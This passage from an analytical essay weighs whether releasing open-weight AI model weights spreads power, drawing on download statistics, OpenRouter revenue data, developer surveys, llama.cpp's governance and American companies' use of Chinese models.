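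In a July 2024 public letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg gave further reasons for releasing Meta's models openly. Meta does not rely on selling access to models, so it loses less revenue by giving them away than OpenAI would. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta depends on Apple's phones.

These are the motives of a company that is behind its competitors, and they resemble IBM's in 1999. They are self-interested, but they don't show that Meta ended up with more power than it would have had with closed models. Competitors could also read and use most of the improvements outsiders made. Meta now keeps its most advanced model closed, which it would have little reason to do if openness reliably strengthened it.

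### Are fine-tuned models only barnacles?

LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open training data, argued in 2023 that small businesses could fine-tune open models instead of buying access from large firms. In their preprint, Widder and colleagues replied that firms that adapt open models are "barnacles", dependent on Big Tech for infrastructure and basic design. They also cited a warning from the computer scientist Zeerak Talat that exempting open models from regulation could hurt small firms, because whoever fine-tuned a model would then have to comply instead of its original developer.

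The argument about infrastructure has weakened. *Lab Scale AI* (2024) describes how developers can compress a model, leave nearly all its weights fixed and train a small number of added ones. This works on affordable GPUs, and the method's proponents hoped it would lead to AI "not wed to the interests of Big Tech".

The investment firm Bridgewater recently worked with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, to fine-tune a model on how its investment managers work. Carrigan (2026) discusses this case in *Will models fine-tuned to particular domains start consistently outperforming frontier models?* and argues that the leading labs' business would be in trouble if specialized open-weight models could beat their general ones. This one project doesn't show that specialized models can do so.

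The point about design is still correct, since Bridgewater did not decide what went into the base model. But a firm that fine-tunes a model can switch to a different one and reuse the valuable part of the project, which is the record of how its expert staff make decisions. Because several developers offer strong models under permissive licences, no single developer has much power over the firms that build on its work.

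In 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a different argument for openness. They warned that if governments licensed AI developers, only a few kinds of model would survive, leaving everyone dependent on systems with the same faults. They saw open models as a way to avoid this monoculture. Widder and colleagues replied that the monoculture already exists, and that a handful of popular open models would create the same single points of failure.

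Some supporters of open weights agree with that reply. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to every application built on it. They add that the developer of an open model cannot repair all the copies, whereas the host of a closed one can.

A framework published in November 2026 lists "market deconcentration" among the benefits of open weights, on the grounds that they lower barriers to entry and bring in more developers. It gives no new measurements to support this, and one of the two organizations behind it, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), releases open-weight models itself. The framework also concedes that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to serve.

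Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had made a more careful version of the case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that open models can increase competition among the companies that build on them, and that they let more people decide how a model should behave. But they thought open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialized chips, citing Widder, West and Whittaker. The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both expect openness to help firms that use models and to do little about firms that own data centres, but they differ on how much that help is worth.

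### Remedies

In the Nature version of their article, Widder and his co-authors say that openness will achieve little unless governments also enforce antitrust law and protect data privacy. Antitrust action could stop a cloud company from favouring its own models, or a search company from favouring its own chatbot, but it is slow. After a US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized search, Google went on adding Gemini to its search engine while the court considered remedies. Privacy law could stop platforms from training on what their users write. Its effect on competition is less certain, because strict rules on personal data can also burden newcomers that have no users of their own to ask for consent.

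Public infrastructure is the remedy that most directly addresses compute, but the critics doubt its usual form, in which a government pays for researchers to use AI computing. AI Now has objected that such programmes, including the planned US National AI Research Resource, generally rent capacity from large cloud companies, so public money strengthens the firms it was supposed to provide an alternative to.

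Open Future, a European think tank, accepts most of the critics' diagnosis. In its *AI and the Commons* (2024), which followed a discussion with the researchers who wrote the preprint, Alicja Peszkowska says that openness can both challenge and enable concentrated power, which the group calls the "Paradox of Open". Open Future wants to keep openness and have the European Union invest in publicly accessible computing and trustworthy shared datasets.

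An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, released in 2022, on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built for the French government. They combined 498 datasets under an elaborate data governance system. Widder and colleagues treat Jean Zay as the rare exception to public reliance on cloud companies, but they also note that BLOOM ran on Amazon's cloud when serving users, for which the researchers had no public compute.

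Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, a language model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Swisscom, the largely state-owned telephone company, offers it to businesses, so they can use it without going through an American cloud provider. But Alps still uses Nvidia chips, and the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

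Alps has a little over 10,000 of these chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. At OpenAI's ratio of one H100 per 1,150 users, serving Switzerland's nine million people would take nearly 8,000 of them. A rich country could afford that, but it would have to build a second Alps or give up most of the scientific work it built the first one for.

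## Has the release of model weights spread power in practice?

Since 2025, researchers have gathered a good deal of data on who builds open-weight models, who runs them, and who reaches paying users. These are different kinds of power, and most studies measure only one. The data provide a fairly direct test of the weaker claim, that openness alone is not enough to spread power. They provide less evidence about the stronger claim, that openness as large firms practise it adds to their power.

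### Who builds the models that people download

The largest study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), measures the power to build models that other people choose. It analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. Because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses, most comparisons count a download only if the model was less than a year old.

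They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers have 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one developer has 70% and three others have 10% each, it is 0.52, and a monopoly scores 1. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest developers, so they also calculated the Gini coefficient, which reflects inequality among all developers, including the smallest.

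In 2021 the index stood between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on whether one compares developers or countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Much of the change followed the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists and small groups adapted. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. The three companies' decline also appears when the researchers credit each adapted model to the developer of its base model, so outsiders repackaging Google's and Meta's work does not fully explain it.

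Concentration began to rise again in 2025, with Chinese companies in the lead. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14%. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year, but it may have used a different method, so the two figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

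For the most popular models, which make up about half of all downloads, paid annotators also recorded who made each model and what its developer disclosed:

| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models made by companies | 69% | 37% |
| Models made by individual users | 17% | 39% |
| Models with disclosed and available training data | 79.3% | 39% |

The fall in disclosure supports the critics. Developers increasingly publish what others need to run a model but not what they would need to build a similar one. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the OSI's definition requires.

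Four of the nine researchers who did the download study work at Hugging Face, which benefits if people see its site as a place where power spreads. But nobody outside the company could have obtained the logs, and the team published the dataset. The bigger problem is that downloads don't measure revenue, or even use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to ten million people counts as one download, and closed models aren't counted at all. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost most of their combined share of these downloads in the same years that OpenAI's ChatGPT became one of the most popular products in the world.

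The typical downloaded model is also very different from ChatGPT. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Mistral Large 3. Large American firms lost their lead in publishing models of this kind, but that lead was never the main source of their power.

### Who earns money from models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) looked at the power to reach paying users. They used May to September 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers a single connection to hundreds of models from different companies.

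Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed ones. They did nearly as well on the usual tests, scoring about 90% as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one, and a year later it took 13. Yet open models handled only about 20% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's.

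Part of the price difference comes from competition among hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open weights spread the power to run models commercially, since a firm that could not train DeepSeek-V3 can still sell access to it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines OpenRouter's data with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, likewise finds rapid growth in the number of model makers and hosts, and attributes it to open-source entrants.

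But many customers stayed with closed models that were more expensive than open ones and did worse on the tests. Qwen 235B, an open model, answered 75% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It cost about a tenth as much, but GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to a better and cheaper open model wherever one existed.

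That number is shaky because it depends on the assumptions that OpenRouter, with less than 1% of the market, resembles the rest, and that test scores capture what customers want. Somebody who pays ten times as much for a coding model may be getting something that a science test doesn't measure. Still, only a very large hidden difference in quality could explain the whole pattern. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models also play a part. Releasing a model's weights gives competitors none of these advantages, as the weaker claim predicts.

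Low revenue from open models is partly a gain for customers, who keep the money that hosts don't charge them. It also makes it harder for a developer to pay for training its next model, unless it has another business or a patient investor.

### From trying a model to relying on it

Open models did much better on OpenRouter a year later. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google led for 51 weeks. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, judging by the length of the tasks each can complete.

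OpenRouter is a skewed sample, though, because its main attraction is that it makes switching between models easy. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic instead, and OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT or run models on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it, partly because they overrepresent models that programmers cannot easily reach elsewhere. The results also depend on the measure used. In June 2026 the five busiest models by tokens were all open-weight, but open models did not yet lead in the number of requests (Business Standard, 2026).

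Nagle and Yue point out that this bias strengthens their result, because if even OpenRouter's adventurous users mostly chose closed models, other customers probably did so more often. By the same reasoning, the August ranking makes open models look more popular than they are in the market as a whole. The payments firm Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, so the company will soon lose its independence.

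In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in a working product, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

The most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which 27% of developers named. Security and compliance came a close second at 26%. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those who still used them, but they more often mentioned trouble operating the models. These details make the cost figure weaker evidence for the critics.

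Differences by company size support the same conclusion. Among professional developers, the share with closed models in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share with open models rises only from 53% to 57%. If the price of compute were the main obstacle to using open models, that second gap should be wider, because large enterprises can afford the compute. SlashData concludes that the shortage is in hosting, maintenance and tools. A company that rents a closed model also gets the engineers who keep it running. That service is a source of power, which the critics' emphasis on chips and data centres tends to obscure.

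### Who maintains the software for running models at home

People who want to avoid hosting companies can run a model on their own computer, often with a free program called llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama on an ordinary processor, because Meta's code was written for an expensive Nvidia card. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines who controls this software. It extends the original critique, which Widder co-wrote, from data centres to laptops.

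The three classified 7,681 code contributions that the project had accepted by March 2026 by the part of the program each one changed and by its author's employer. Individual contributors made roughly 65% of the contributions in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took on more of the work. The individuals' share could have fallen even if they were contributing more code than ever.

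Nvidia's role has grown fastest in the code for Vulkan, a shared standard for programming graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia did almost none of this work before late 2024 and about half of it by 2026. One of its engineers added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version that works on all chips could follow. Lee and colleagues interpret this as an incumbent steering code meant for any manufacturer's chips towards its own hardware.

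That reading is plausible but a little one-sided. Faster code for Nvidia's cards doesn't slow down other companies' cards, and the project's openness has also helped Nvidia's rivals. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads got their cards working by adding a thin translation layer to code that other people had written for Nvidia's cards.

The study's evidence on unpaid work is stronger. Companies that release models made only 6.7% of the contributions to the code that llama.cpp needs to run those models, while the core team and people with no known employer made nearly two-thirds. When Alibaba or Google publishes a model, the company can largely count on others to make it work on millions of home computers.

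In February 2026 Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team became employees of Hugging Face. Their own small company had some money from investors but no lasting income. Hugging Face now employs the people who decide what goes into llama.cpp and runs the site from which the program can download models directly. Its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, although it reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate.

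llama.cpp is still under the MIT licence, so if Hugging Face misuses its position, anyone can copy the project and carry on without it. This would make it very hard for Hugging Face to start charging for the program or to block models from rival sites, and the company knows that. One objection is therefore that Hugging Face's position doesn't matter much.

But a copy comes without the maintainers. Whoever took it over would have to support 17 kinds of hardware and the 104 model families that the program already runs, and keep up with new models. A few volunteers could not do that for long, so chip makers and other large companies are the most likely to manage it. The right to leave limits what Hugging Face can do to users but gives them little say in how the software develops. So far, though, Lee and colleagues have shown dependence on a few organizations but little actual harm from it. Somebody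 with a laptop can run a model without paying a cloud company or asking its permission.

### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models are the hardest case to judge. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

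These details come from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. The committees see a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress paid to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

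On the question of who has the power to run models, this case counts against the critics. Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen, and because the copy runs on American servers, Airbnb can use it without sending customers' messages to China. American developers of closed models lose a sale. Airbnb and DoorDash are big businesses, but they don't own the large data centres or train the leading models, and open weights have made them less dependent on the companies that do.

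The developers still keep some influence. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. American companies would keep the versions they had downloaded, so the developers' leverage comes from control over future versions. They have less leverage than a cloud provider has over its customers, but it still matters because models go out of date within months.

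The power to build models has mostly moved from one group of well-funded companies to another. Alibaba and Tencent are giants with their own cloud platforms. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are younger and smaller, which makes them better examples of power spreading. According to the committees, state investment funds and subsidized compute help the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. An American official worried about Beijing would see this as power passing to a rival state, but a customer in Brazil or Indonesia may well be better off choosing between suppliers from two competing countries than having only one.

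Chinese developers still depend on chips that they don't control. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are in other countries. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The US government may therefore be able to delay the successors to Kimi K3, although it cannot recall Kimi K3 itself.

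Distillation could make up for some of the lost compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are making wider use of American models' outputs in training, which could undercut the chip rules. Chinese releases over the next year should be a better test of the critics' view of compute than any of the download statistics. Control of chips matters about as much as the critics think if those releases slow sharply, and less if they keep coming every few months.

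The House committees complained that American companies had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative.

Ergo fits the stronger claim better than most releases do, because Amazon rents out the computers on which many customers would run it. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) suggests a further benefit. Using data from Hugging Face, it estimates that the immediate returns from openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and that owners gain later, when outside developers' knowledge improves the next generation of models. The method assumes that owners choose openness because it pays in the long run, so it explains how a firm might gain better than it proves that the firm does. Amazon's customers can also move Ergo's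 weights to a rival cloud or to their own servers, and Amazon will earn hosting fees only from those who stay.
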